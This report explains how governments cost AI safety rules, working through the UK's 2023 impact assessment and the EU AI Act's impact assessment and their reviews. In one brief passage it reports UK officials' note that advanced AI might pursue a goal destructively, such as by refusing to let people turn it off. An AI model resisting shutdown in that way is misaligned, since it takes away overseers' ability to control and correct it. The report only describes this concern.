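# How treasury and productivity agencies model the costs and benefits of AI safety rules

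## What is a regulatory impact analysis, and who carries one out for AI rules?

A regulatory impact analysis is an official study of the costs and benefits of a proposed rule. Civil servants prepare it before ministers or agency heads decide whether to make the rule. British and European officials call the document an impact assessment, and American officials call it a regulatory impact analysis. In Australia it is an impact analysis, or a regulation impact statement when the federal government decides jointly with the states. The documents are broadly similar, so this report calls them all impact analyses.

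Regulatory impact analysis is much older than AI regulation. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Australian Government Impact Analysis Framework* (2026) dates Australia's version to 1986. The American version rests on Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton issued in 1993, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*. Officials use the same method to assess home energy standards and time off work for public duties.

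Governments have now applied regulatory impact analysis to AI. The UK government estimated the cost of three ways of regulating the technology. The European Commission estimated the cost of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, before proposing it. Australia's Productivity Commission, a public body that advises on economic policy, made its own calculation before advising against a law specific to AI. In the United States, each agency assesses the rules it writes, so the evidence on AI is spread across separate rulemakings.

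### The steps in order

Officials must first show that a problem exists, how large it is and why it will persist unless the state acts. At this step, economists usually look for a market failure, such as when a company does not pay for the harm its product does to third parties. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2026), which checks British analyses, lists a weak case for intervention among the most common reasons for failing an analysis.

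The next step is to set the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. Every later figure is a difference from it. If AI companies would have tested their systems anyway, a rule that requires testing adds no costs and prevents no additional harm. Many Australian regulations lapse after ten years, and when a department wants to renew one unchanged, the baseline assumes it has already lapsed, so the renewal is treated as a new regulation.

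Then officials list the options. An Australian agency must include the status quo and at least one alternative to regulation, unless it can show that no such alternative would work. If the governing party promised the rule in an election, the agency may compare it only with the status quo. British departments narrow a long list to a short one, and must consider exempting small firms. The Regulatory Policy Committee complains that departments often fail to consider doing nothing.

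The fourth step is to estimate the effects of each option. British departments follow the UK government's *Better Regulation Framework* (2023), under which they should monetise an effect (put a sum of money on it) where they can. If they can't, they should count the businesses and households affected, and if that isn't possible either, they should describe the effect in words. Analysts have some techniques for putting a price on effects that are hard to value, including a standard value for preventing a death, and official manuals offer advice on catastrophe and uncertainty, but some effects are still only described in words.

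Officials then discount the monetised effects and compare the options. In *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, Jeffrey Clark (2025) told American agencies to choose the approach with the largest net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise. He also asks for qualitative evidence on effects that are hard to measure, so the option with the largest monetised total is not automatically chosen. British ministers receive a table with separate totals for society, business and households, and a second table on matters such as trade, innovation and the environment.

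Last, the analysis goes to whoever checks it. How much that check is worth varies a great deal between governments.

### Discounting, with an example

Costs and benefits fall in different years, and analysts do not add them up at face value. They shrink later sums by a yearly percentage, the discount rate, on the reasoning that people would rather have a pound now than a pound in ten years, and that money in hand can earn a return in the meantime. The result is the net present value:

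NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over t = 0, 1, …, T

Bₜ and Cₜ are the monetised benefits and costs in year t, r is the discount rate, and T is the last year in the calculation.

Take an invented rule that makes companies test their AI systems for use in fraud before release. In the first year (t = 0) companies spend £10 million on setting up the tests and the government spends £2 million on an inspectorate, and nobody is any safer yet. In each of the next two years companies spend £4 million, the government spends £1 million, and consumers lose £11.5 million less to fraud. The yearly balances are −£12 million, +£6.5 million and +£6.5 million. Undiscounted, they sum to +£1 million. At a discount rate of 3% the sum, in millions of pounds, is:

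−12 + 6.5/1.03 + 6.5/1.03² = −12 + 6.31 + 6.13 = +0.44

At 7% the last two terms shrink to 6.07 and 5.68, and the total becomes −£0.25 million, so changing the discount rate alone turns a rule that passes into one that fails. The effect is much larger over longer periods. A benefit of £1 that arrives in fifty years counts for about 23p at 3% and about 3p at 7%.

Suppose the same tests would also make some rare disaster less likely, and the analysts cannot say by how much. They describe the effect in a paragraph, but the net present value at 3% stays at +£0.44 million. A minister can give the paragraph more weight than the number, but must judge how much without a calculation. Leaving unquantified benefits out of the total is the most consequential feature of the method for AI safety rules, because it is much easier to price tests than disasters that did not happen.

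### Cost-benefit analysis, compliance cost and budget cost

People often quote a figure for what a rule "costs" without saying which of three different calculations produced it. A full cost-benefit analysis counts effects on everybody, and for the invented rule it gives the +£0.44 million above. A compliance-cost estimate counts only what companies spend to meet the requirements, which here is £18 million over three years, or £6 million a year. A budget estimate counts only the government's own spending and revenue, here £4 million. A critic who puts the cost at £18 million and a minister who puts it at £4 million can both be right, but neither figure shows whether the rule is worth having.

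Official practice keeps the three apart. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Australian Government Impact Analysis Framework Practical Guide for Agencies* tells agencies to report "regulatory burden", which covers compliance spending and the cost of delays, as a yearly average over ten years without discounting, so the figure can't be compared directly with a discounted benefit. Australian agencies also remove budget estimates from the version they publish, because the government releases those through its Budget. The main British measure for business is also a yearly figure, but it is net of any direct gains the rule brings to firms.

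### Who does the work, and who can stop a rule

The department or agency that wants a rule normally writes the analysis of it. This is a clear conflict of interest, and review offices exist largely to limit it. Treasuries both guide such analysis and have their own work reviewed. HM Treasury publishes the Green Book, the British manual on appraising public policy, but it also drafts laws, and the Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion impact of Financial Services and Markets Bill* (2026) gave a favourable verdict on the Treasury's work.

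| Body | Role | Power over a proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting departments and agencies | Write the rule and its impact analysis | Choose whether to press on, subject to approval from above |
| Treasuries | Set methods of appraisal; analyse their own rules | Do not rate other departments' analyses |
| Productivity Commission (Australia) | Publishes studies that departments can use | Comments only |
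| Productivity Commission (New Zealand, closed in 2024) | Published similar studies | Commented only |
| Regulatory Policy Committee (UK) | Rates analyses green or red | Comments only |
| Regulatory Scrutiny Board (EU) | Gives positive or negative opinions | Can block, with one route round it |
| Office of Impact Analysis (Australia) | Advises agencies and publishes their analyses | Comments only |
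| Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (US) | Reviews significant rules and their analyses | Can block by returning a rule |

Only two of these bodies can hold a rule back. The EU's Regulatory Scrutiny Board has nine full-time members, four of them from outside the Commission. According to the European Commission's *What it does*, a proposal with an impact assessment needs a positive opinion from the Board, with or without reservations, before it can go forward for adoption. After two negative opinions, only the Vice-President for Inter-institutional Relations and Foresight can put the proposal to the Commissioners. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU bodies, concludes that the Board has "a significant influence" on what the Commission decides. The Commission announced changes to the Board's role in April 2026. According to the European Commission's *A Simpler,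 Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026), the Board will see more proposals, but will issue formal opinions only on major ones and recommendations on the rest.

The American office, known as OIRA, belongs to the White House budget office. According to the Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, OIRA has 90 days to review a significant rule and can extend the review once by 30 days, and the agency cannot publish the rule in the meantime. OIRA can return a rule because the analysis is poor or because the rule does not fit the President's priorities. Since April 2025, its review has also covered agencies that were previously outside it, including the Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, because President Trump extended it to them.

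The British committee has no such power. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *RPC opinion time off for public duties consultation options* (2026) describes the committee's rating as "advisory". A department with a red rating may still ask Cabinet for agreement if it discloses the rating, though the guidance strongly advises against this. Some departments ask anyway. In February 2026 the Regulatory Policy Committee (2026) gave a red rating to the analyses behind new energy standards for homes and other buildings, and its notice the following month still named the regulations that would bring the standards into force. Stephen Gibson, the committee's chair, suggested in The House's *Reforming the Better Regulation Framework is an opportunity to work more closely* that such a department should have to explain itself to a parliamentary committee, and he admitted that few members of either House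 knew his committee existed.

The ratings do lead departments to improve their analyses. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *How the quality of regulatory assessments compares across departments* (2026) reports that only 6 of 122 analyses since 2023 ended with a red rating, but that only 70% earned a green one at first submission. About a quarter passed after the committee had sent comments and the department had done more work. A green rating means that the evidence is adequate, whether or not the policy is good.

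Australia has the lightest check of the four. Under the framework of July 2026, the agency assesses its own analysis and a senior official signs a statement that it is sufficient. The analysis usually runs to about three pages. A longer version is compulsory only if the Prime Minister or Cabinet asks for one, or if the agency wants a mandatory standard that departs from an international one, which could well happen with AI. It is hard to see how self-assessment will produce the "improved scrutiny" that the responsible minister promises, although the agency must publish the analysis and the signatory's name within five working days of announcing the policy.

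The framework also lets an agency use a Productivity Commission report in its own analysis. Where Cabinet has required the longer version, the agency may certify that the report already meets that requirement, but it must still add a short summary and an estimate of regulatory burden. New Zealand, by contrast, closed its productivity commission to free resources for a new regulation agency, according to the New Zealand Treasury's *New Zealand Productivity Commission Act Repeal Bill* (2024). The Ministry for Regulation's *Our work* says that departments there must now engage with the ministry before they take a regulatory change to Cabinet.

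### When governments may skip the analysis

Governments generally exempt small rules from review, but they measure size differently. The UK reviews regulations whose net direct effect on business, whether a cost or a saving, exceeds £10 million a year. Bills go to the committee whatever their size. Because the £10 million test excludes the harm a rule might prevent, a low-cost regulation against a very large danger could fall below the threshold, unless the department and the committee's staff agree to treat it as an exception. Australia has one threshold for regulatory burden (A$20 million over ten years) and another for economic and social effects (A$200 million a year). Benefits alone can meet the second, as in the Office of Impact Analysis's example of a health measure that would save 34 lives a year. American agencies must submit rules with an annual effect of $100 million or more, and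 also rules that raise novel legal or policy issues, as many AI rules would however little they cost.

Whether an AI rule needs an analysis depends on its legal form as well as its size. The British framework covers statutory provisions, so a purely voluntary code for AI companies would not need one. Australia's framework includes industry codes with government backing. The American order covers some agency guidance, but it binds only agencies, so laws passed by Congress do not go through OIRA.

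Each government has further exemptions. The UK government's *Measures that require scrutiny by the Regulatory Policy Committee* exempts some rules from independent review, including those that implement international commitments or court judgments. Such a rule still needs an analysis if it passes the £10 million threshold, and the committee must review it if it passes £100 million a year. American exemptions include most military and foreign-affairs rules, and OIRA's head can exempt whole categories of rules. In October 2025, OIRA shortened reviews of rules that remove regulation and encouraged agencies to use legal exemptions from the longer procedures, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Speeding Up Deregulation*. Australia's Prime Minister can waive an analysis for urgent and unforeseen events, or where preparing one might leak market-sensitive plans. National security is not a ground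 for exemption in Australia, so the agency still writes the analysis and blacks out the secret parts before publication.

Urgency is the exemption most open to abuse, since a government can create it by starting late. British ministers can agree to legislate first and supply the analysis afterwards. In the EU, the April 2026 changes allow the Commission, in exceptional cases, to adopt a proposal without an impact assessment if it publishes a shorter analysis, including costs and benefits, within three months. Its criteria for urgency include a "political context creating a need for urgent action". The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, objects that this resembles the self-made urgency the Ombudsman had already criticised, and that the Board has no power to test the claim. The objection seems fair given the wording. The Commission promises to record its reasons each time, but one of its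 own members decides whether to waive the normal standards.

Even when the European Commission has analysed a proposed EU law, the official figures can be for a text quite different from the one that companies have to obey. The Commission sends its proposal to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, and those two institutions can then rewrite it. Both have undertaken to assess their own substantial amendments when they think it appropriate. According to the Commission, the Parliament used to assess some of its amendments but has stopped, and the Council has never assessed any.

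## How did the UK government price three ways of regulating AI?

The UK government published a white paper on AI regulation in March 2023, along with an impact analysis, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023). Officials compared three approaches with a baseline in which the UK made no new rules and the EU passed its AI Act as drafted in April 2021.

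The lightest approach was a set of voluntary principles, such as fairness and transparency, which existing regulators could apply within the powers they already had. The government's preferred approach added a legal duty for those regulators to have regard to the principles, and new central staff to monitor risks and coordinate the work. Neither approach put new legal obligations on companies. The strictest approach was a central AI regulator enforcing rules copied from the draft AI Act, including bans on some uses, checks on high-risk systems before release, and fines of up to 6% of a company's global revenue.

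All three options had a negative net present value over ten years. The figures below are in millions of pounds at 2019 prices, discounted at 3.5% a year, and do not always add up because of rounding.

| | Voluntary principles | Duty on regulators (preferred) | Central regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 45.0 | 131.6 | 385.3 |
| Companies: reading the rules | 2.7 | 5.2 | 33.7 |
| Companies: compliance | 107.4 | 201.9 | 6,664.0 |
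| Companies: lost profit | 48.4 | 48.4 | 483.7 |
| Benefit: extra demand from public trust | 35.9 | 35.9 | 56.7 |
| **Net present value** | **−167.6** | **−351.1** | **−7,510.1** |
| Reduction in harm (not monetised) | Low | Medium | High |

### Where the £7.5 billion comes from

Compliance makes up 88% of the cost of the central regulator. Officials began with the cost of a single AI system. They assumed that a high-risk system would cost £36,981 to bring into line, and that a less risky one that deals directly with people would cost £3,305. Both figures come from the study behind the EU's own analysis. Officials put 8.1% of systems in the high-risk group and 39% in the less risky one, and assumed that the rest would cost nothing. The average is:

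0.081 × £36,981 + 0.39 × £3,305 = £4,284 per system

Next they counted companies. The UK had 3,269 AI businesses in 2022, and 431,671 other firms had adopted at least one AI technology by 2020. Officials projected these numbers forward to 3,388 and about 573,000 for 2023. Every AI business would have to comply. So would 40% of the adopters, roughly the share that build their own AI, but at only half the cost per system, because AI matters less to their business. Almost all adopters are small. Officials assumed one system for a small firm, two for a medium-sized one and three for a large one, which averages about 1.05. The adopters' bill for 2023 is therefore roughly:

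573,000 × 40% × 50% × 1.05 × £4,284 = £515 million

The official figure is £512.8 million, and the AI businesses add only £48.8 million. If the combined £561.6 million a year stayed the same for ten years, the discounted total would be about £4.8 billion. The total is instead £6.664 billion because officials expected the number of companies and the number of systems per company to keep growing.

About 91% of the compliance cost falls on ordinary firms that have built some AI for their own use, at an average of about £2,200 each in 2023. The £7.5 billion estimate is therefore a poor guide to what AI safety rules cost in general. On the same figures, binding rules for AI businesses alone would have required less than a tenth of the compliance spending. Officials did not estimate the cost of that option, or of one aimed at frontier developers.

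The next largest item is lost profit. Officials estimated that the bans would close 3.25% of AI businesses, or about 110 companies. They multiplied the number of companies by an average revenue of £3.4 million and a profit margin of 10%, which gave about £37 million for 2023 and £483.7 million over the decade. The bans covered systems that manipulate people subliminally or exploit children in ways that cause harm, and social scoring by public authorities. The total counts the lost profit as a cost but includes no benefit from preventing these harms.

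The regulator itself would be fairly cheap, with 300 staff at £106,000 each and a 10% allowance for optimism, or £34.9 million in 2023.

The total probably includes too much compliance cost. Even in the baseline, British companies that sell AI in the EU have to follow the AI Act, so British rules that matched it would add less to their costs. Officials acknowledged that there were such exporters, but their worked example applies the full cost to every AI business. The error is probably small, since AI businesses account for so little of the total.

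### Why the preferred option looks so much cheaper

Nobody knew what companies would spend to follow non-binding principles. For both the voluntary principles and the duty on regulators, officials assumed 10% of the AI Act's cost per company. They assumed that more companies would act under the duty (80% of AI businesses and 10% of adopters) than under the voluntary principles (50% and 5%). They also assumed that lost profit would be a tenth of that under the AI Act in each case. Neither approach bans anything new, but officials expected regulators to enforce existing law more strictly.

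Compliance with the central regulator's rules costs 33 times as much as compliance under the duty. Both calculations use the same population of companies, risk groups and starting cost per system, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed percentages. For adopters, the central regulator's rules cost ten times as much per company and apply to four times as many companies, so the total cost is 40 times as high, compared with 12.5 times for AI businesses.

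Officials rated these percentages red in their log of assumptions and wrote "No evidence to support this estimate" next to them. They did the same for the 50% discount given to adopters. It is reasonable to expect binding rules to cost more than non-binding ones, but the analysis has no evidence for how much more. Officials wrote that they could not yet estimate the effects accurately and had included the numbers to show how they proposed to calculate them.

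### The one benefit with a price

The only monetised benefit is extra profit for AI businesses. The argument is that better regulation makes people trust AI more, so they buy more of it. Experts consulted by the government estimated that either of the lighter approaches would raise trust by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and that the central regulator would raise it by 0.08. Officials counted 40% of the rise, because regulation affects two of the five sources of risk that customers perceive. They then multiplied by 0.12, a coefficient from a study of online shopping that links perceived risk to the intention to buy. With AI revenues of £11,232 million and a 10% profit margin, the gain from either lighter approach in 2023 is:

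0.05 × 0.40 × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 0.10 = £2.7 million

A similar calculation for the data that more trusting customers would share adds £0.1 million.

This method comes from *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for AI governance* (2023), which the government commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics. The consultants compared a central AI regulator with changes to the rules of existing sector regulators. They concluded that a rise in trust could offset a significant part of what regulation would cost the AI market, yet in the official totals it offsets less than 1% of the cost of the central regulator. The results differ partly because Frontier Economics looked at the value of the AI market, whereas officials counted only profits and set them against the spending of a couple of hundred thousand adopters. The evidence is also thin, as the consultants called their finding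 on trust indicative, and officials rated both the trust estimates and the shopping coefficient red.

Officials also tried to estimate the value of clearer rules. If these closed 10% to 20% of the gap between a central and an optimistic forecast of British firms' AI spending, the firms would spend an extra £2 billion to £4 billion a year by 2025. Officials left this out of the total, which seems right because extra spending is not in itself a benefit.

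### Harm without a sum

Officials expected the central regulator to reduce harm the most, but did not put a monetary value on the reduction under any approach. This omission is the main reason all three totals are negative. Officials also left out some costs, including higher consumer prices, harmless products lost to the bans, court cases and any slowdown in innovation. The negative totals therefore show only that compliance would cost companies and the government more than AI businesses would gain from public trust, not that the rules would do more damage than good.

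The stated reasons for the omission are that harms depend heavily on context and that the literature has no monetary estimates for many of them, such as bias. Frontier Economics also considered it impossible, for now, to quantify the benefit of preventing harm, and warned against drawing conclusions from the numbers alone.

The official analysis includes the consultants' rough estimate for one kind of harm, workplace discrimination. A 2018 study put its cost to the British economy at £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of that cost and regulation prevented 10% of AI's share, the benefit would be roughly £100 million. Officials published the calculation as a case study but left it out of the totals. The 2018 report was no longer online, so they could not tell what period the £127 billion covered. If it was an annual figure, the benefit over ten years would be more than £800 million after discounting,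 enough to make the preferred option's total positive. The 1% and 10% are guesses, but so are the percentages used to calculate the compliance costs, which the totals include.

Early on, in their discussion of market failures, officials noted that AI with human-level abilities in any field could pose existential risks, meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. They said this could happen if someone programmed the AI to do something devastating, or if the AI pursued a useful goal by destructive means, such as refusing to let people turn it off. They concluded that it would be "prudent and sensible" to build the capacity to regulate such risks.

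Officials did not return to the subject when they assessed the options. They gave no probability or monetary value, and they did not ask which approach would reduce the danger most. They mention irreversibility only when discussing business investment, which is costly to undo. The calculation also covers only ten years, so it would leave out a later disaster even if officials had put a price on one.

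### Why the government preferred an option with a negative total

Doing nothing had the highest net present value. The duty on regulators cost £183.5 million more on balance than the voluntary principles and brought the same monetised benefit. Officials therefore chose on other grounds. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had three objectives: economic growth, public trust in AI, and Britain's standing as a global leader in the technology. Reducing harm came under public trust rather than being a separate objective.

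The duty did well against these objectives because it would coordinate regulators and help the less experienced ones, at little cost to companies. Officials accepted that the central regulator would reduce risks significantly, but objected that it would be burdensome and inflexible and would probably deter innovation. They also argued that the government could start with small changes, watch the results and legislate later if it needed to. They admitted that this would leave a delay between a new risk appearing and a law to deal with it, but judged the delay acceptable. The government planned to begin without even the duty, and to drop the idea if the principles worked well enough on their own.

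This choice implies a rough range for how much officials valued the unpriced effects. To prefer the duty to the voluntary principles, they must have valued its additional benefits at £183.5 million or more. They must also have valued the central regulator's further reduction in harm, less any unpriced costs, at under £7,159 million, or they would have preferred that option. They didn't defend either figure, though a breakeven analysis would at least have shown readers how much harm the stricter rules had to prevent.

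### What happens when the assumptions change

Officials tested how far the totals moved when they changed some of the inputs. The results are again in millions of pounds.

| Assumption changed | Voluntary principles | Duty on regulators | Central regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −167.6 | −351.1 | −7,510.1 |
| Fewer companies act | −108.0 | −260.6 | −4,354.2 |
| More companies act | −338.8 | −519.2 | −10,537.3 |
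| Twice as many systems per company | −274.9 | −553.0 | −14,174.1 |
| 33% of systems are high-risk | −398.8 | −785.9 | −21,861.1 |
| Smaller effect on trust | −199.3 | −382.8 | −7,559.1 |
| Larger effect on trust | −81.9 | −265.4 | −7,379.0 |

The 33% comes from a survey of start-ups, a third of which thought the AI Act might class them as high-risk. Using this figure nearly triples the estimated cost of the central regulator, so the estimate depends heavily on how a law defines high-risk.

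Officials took the wide range of results for the central regulator as a further reason to reject it. This reasoning is one-sided, because most of the tests vary costs, the rest vary trust, and none assigns any value to the harm prevented, so it is unsurprising that no total turned positive. Officials also did not vary the assumption that makes their preferred option cheap, which is that the duty would lead companies to spend 10% of the AI Act cost. At 30%, compliance would cost about £606 million rather than £201.9 million. The duty would still be far cheaper than the central regulator, but its total would be more than twice as negative.

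### Review and replacement

On the front page of the analysis, the box for the Regulatory Policy Committee's opinion is empty, although the document has a committee reference number. The committee's online collection, *RPC opinions*, lists no opinion on AI regulation, but it covers only analyses made under the latest version of the British framework.

The Regulatory Policy Committee gave no formal opinion on the AI analysis, most likely because the analysis never got beyond the consultation stage. The committee did review the analysis for the same department's data bill when it reached its final stage, and its formal opinion, *Data Use and Access Bill* (2024), rated that analysis fit for purpose. In the committee's *15 Year Anniversary Review of the RPC* (2024), its chair wrote that recent changes to the framework would involve the committee earlier. Under the current rules, the government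 would find it hard to avoid submitting the AI proposals to the committee, since the preferred option required a bill and would cost business £29.7 million a year, nearly three times the threshold for regulations.

The UK government's February 2024 consultation response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, summarises 64 written replies from members of the public and organisations about the analysis. More than half of the respondents disagreed that it covered current and future harms comprehensively, and many of these critics pointed to existential and systemic risks. Respondents were evenly split on how officials had assessed the three approaches, with just over a third in favour and a similar share against. People who answer a technical consultation are not a representative sample. Officials had hoped that the consultation would supply the missing evidence, but the government's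 summary contains no new figure for any of the percentages rated red.

Officials promised a final-stage analysis with better estimates, but none appears to have followed, so the 2023 figures seem to be the only official British costing of general AI regulation. The government has not needed another because it has not introduced a general AI bill. It wants international agreement on safeguards first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Meanwhile, it has sought narrower powers to inspect AI companies and test their systems through an amendment to a cyber security bill, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026).

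The old figures are of limited use for new proposals. The rules that officials costed for the central regulator predate ChatGPT's release, and officials noted that the draft AI Act was not designed for systems like it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists gaps in British safeguards, including controls on how companies use AI internally and on the irreversible release of models. The 2023 analysis has no separate cost estimate for either.

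## How did the European Commission cost the AI Act, and what did its reviewers say?

The European Commission published its *Impact Assessment* (2021) of the AI Act on 21 April 2021, the same day it proposed the law. The Commission estimated what companies would spend on compliance, but it described the harm the law would prevent without putting a figure on it. There is therefore no net present value like the British one.

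The Commission compared five options, from a voluntary label to binding rules for every AI system. It preferred binding rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. Most of its cost figures came from a study it commissioned from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone.

### From one AI system to the whole market

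In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) used the Standard Cost Model, a common way of estimating the cost of red tape. They broke each legal requirement into tasks, estimated how many minutes each task would take, and multiplied the time by a wage of €32 an hour. Then they added the cost of specialist staff and outside services. Human oversight, for example, would require a tenth of a data scientist's year (€6,400), €500 of software and 27 hours of other work (€864).

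| Requirement | Cost per system |
|---|---|
| Quality of training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users and authorities | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| **Total** | **€29,277** |

The researchers assumed that a typical system costs €170,000 to develop. The €29,277 compliance cost is 17.2% of that, which is the source of the claim that the AI Act adds 17% to the cost of AI. The figure applies to a company that has to comply with all five requirements and doesn't already do any of the work.

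Renda and colleagues argued that the exact development cost was secondary, because they only needed compliance costs as a percentage of it. That holds if compliance costs rise in proportion to the price of a system, which is plausible for testing but doubtful for paperwork. The researchers took many of their task times from standard German government tables, which do not depend on the price of the software.

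To get a total for the EU, they divided forecast spending on AI by €170,000, which gives a number of "AI units", and multiplied by the cost per unit:

total cost = (AI spending ÷ €170,000) × high-risk share × cost per unit

The spending figures came from two market-research forecasts of the EU's AI investment in 2025, one of €31.7 billion and the other of €66.3 billion. A large system counts as several units.

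The researchers made two large reductions to their cost estimate. First, they subtracted the cost of work that companies would do anyway. They assumed that existing practice could cover at most half the cost, applied the full 50% reduction to the IT industry because it handles the most data, and assumed that other industries would largely catch up by 2025. This cut the average cost by 36%, to €18,629 per unit, or 11% of development cost. Second, they excluded systems outside the high-risk category. They assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk, but wrote that the true share was unknown and would depend on the legal definition.

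With both reductions, compliance in 2025 would cost between €347 million and €726 million. Having an outside body certify every high-risk system would add €727 million under the higher forecast, bringing the total to about €1.5 billion.

### How €29,277 became €6,500

The Commission used the same study and arrived at €6,000 to €7,000 per system. It left out the cost of robustness and accuracy, reasoning that any competent company makes sure its product works. It also left out human oversight, because that cost falls on the company using the system, not the supplier. The remaining three requirements come to €10,780, and the Commission then subtracted about a third for what businesses already do.

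The last step looks like double counting. The researchers' cut of about a third was an average across all five requirements. The Commission had already removed the full cost of the most expensive one as normal business practice, and then applied the same cut to what remained.

Leaving out human oversight is harder to defend, since a cost to users is still a cost of the rule. The Commission estimated that oversight, where appropriate, would cost each user €5,000 to €8,000 a year, but noted under its table of totals that they exclude this cost. Fifty employers using one recruitment system could together spend at least €250,000 a year on oversight, while the supplier would spend €6,500 once. Haataja and Bryson, in *What costs should we expect from the EU’s AI Act*, pointed out that the Commission had excluded some categories of cost, and advised readers to treat its analysis and the supporting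 study as separate sources.

The Commission's estimates for 2025, all based on the higher forecast of AI spending, were:

| Option | Compliance | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary label | €0 to €3 billion | €0 |
| Separate rules for particular uses | No estimate | No estimate |
| Binding rules for high-risk systems | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
| The same, plus voluntary codes (preferred) | As above, and up to €3 billion if companies volunteer | Slightly above €100 million |
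| Binding rules for all systems | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

The Commission estimated much lower verification costs than the study did because it expected most suppliers to check their own systems. Only two groups would need an outside body: makers of products that already go through outside checks, and suppliers of systems that identify people remotely in public places.

The Commission called its figures a theoretical maximum, since suppliers of risky systems would take extra care even without a law. But the figures are not a true maximum, because they also omit outside legal advice. Renda and colleagues found that this advice cost between €250 and €1,600 an hour, but excluded it because nobody could say how many hours a company would need. Most of the experts at the researchers' own workshop also said that the assumed wage of €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists.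 The three requirements that the Commission kept involve only staff time, so doubling the wage would double its estimated cost per system.

### What happens if more systems are high-risk, or companies need new quality systems

Two assumptions matter more than any of these. One is the share of systems that count as high-risk, which the Commission put at 5% to 15%. It reasoned that the high-risk category was meant for exceptional circumstances and so should be small, but it did not count systems to get the range. It also noted that legislators had yet to decide what the category would contain.

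The cost also depends on whether suppliers already have a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting products. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company with 100 employees would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set one up and take one product through certification, plus €71,400 a year to maintain the system. They based this estimate mainly on interviews with one health software expert at Philips. Six of the eleven people who answered a survey at the workshop considered it the most realistic figure.

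The effect of both assumptions can be seen by starting from the higher forecast for 2025. Spending of €66,256 million divided by €170,000 gives about 389,700 units. If 10% are high-risk and each costs €6,500, the total is:

389,741 × 10% × €6,500 = €253 million

Now suppose that one in ten high-risk units comes from a company with 100 employees, a single product and no quality management system. At the low end of the study's range, each such company pays €193,000 + €71,400 = €264,400 in the first year. That adds:

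389,741 × 10% × 10% × €264,400 = €1,030 million

| High-risk share | All suppliers have a quality system | One in ten needs a new one (first year) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €127 million | €642 million |
| 10% | €253 million | €1,284 million |
| 15% | €380 million | €1,926 million |
| 35% | €887 million | €4,493 million |

The total rises in proportion to the high-risk share, but the quality system has a much stronger effect. If only one unit in forty came from such a company, the original total would double. The one-in-ten figure is invented and probably too high, because many units are parts of larger systems and companies with several products need only one quality system. Smaller companies would also pay less. Even so, the assumption about quality systems changes the total so much that it needed evidence.

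The Commission argued that companies whose products already undergo outside checks have quality systems, and that suppliers of remote identification can be presumed to have them because no customer would risk buying from a supplier without one. These are the two groups that need outside certification. But when comparing the options, the Commission also wrote that all providers of high-risk systems would have to set up quality and risk management systems. A start-up selling recruitment software would check its own product, so it belongs to neither group. It might well have to build a quality system from nothing, and the Commission's totals don't include that cost.

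Any such cost would be hardest on small companies. The Commission compared its estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per high-risk system with the average value a business adds in a year, which is €71.6 million for a large company but €69,000 for one with fewer than ten employees. For the smallest companies, the cost of one system would therefore be nearly a tenth of annual value added, before any certification costs.

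### The Regulatory Scrutiny Board's two opinions

Officials submitted a draft in November 2020. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board discussed it on 16 December and gave a negative opinion, which held the proposal back. The Board gave three main reasons (Regulatory Scrutiny Board, 2021). The draft did not explain how the AI Act would fit with the planned liability rules, which cover who pays when AI causes damage. It described the legal form of the options but not their content. It also did not show how large the costs would be for the regulated systems, or whether they would keep small companies out of the market.

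The second reason was the most serious, because it concerned what the law would do. The Board asked why the Commission had chosen four practices to ban, and how it had drawn up the lists of high-risk systems and obligations. It asked for alternatives to each, since these were "choices that policy makers need to be informed about". It also asked how anyone could reliably identify high risks in a technology that the Commission itself described as complex, changing and unpredictable, and how a changing list would give companies legal certainty.

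Officials resubmitted the analysis on 23 February 2021, and the Board gave a positive opinion. It noted "substantial changes and significant improvements", including a clearer account of the options and of how the Act related to other laws. The published version describes three linked initiatives, on AI systems, liability and product safety, and gives the planned timing of each.

In its second opinion, the Board wrote that the analysis still did not justify its cost levels or give their sources, so it was hard to judge whether small companies would face prohibitive barriers. It told officials to explain where and why their figures differed from those in the supporting study.

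The published analysis meets this request only in part. It names the study and gives reasons for setting aside two of the five requirements. It also discusses whether help for small companies, such as free advice and supervised testing, would offset the extra costs. The European Commission concluded that the help would not fully offset them and could not be valued accurately, and that some small companies might stay out of certain markets. The cost per system is still the €6,000 to €7,000 that the Board had questioned.

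The Regulatory Scrutiny Board did not ask for an estimate of the benefits in either opinion. It noted the benefits as the Commission had presented them, in a table with no monetary figures. Its review made the options clearer, but the Board pressed officials harder on what the law would cost than on how much harm it would prevent.

### The €31 billion dispute

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's cost came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank linked to the American Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, rather than from the Commission. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, published in July 2021, the center's analyst Ben Mueller also estimated that the law would reduce AI investment by almost 20% and that a small or medium-sized company with one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. For a company with a turnover of €10 million, that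 would be about 40% of its profits.

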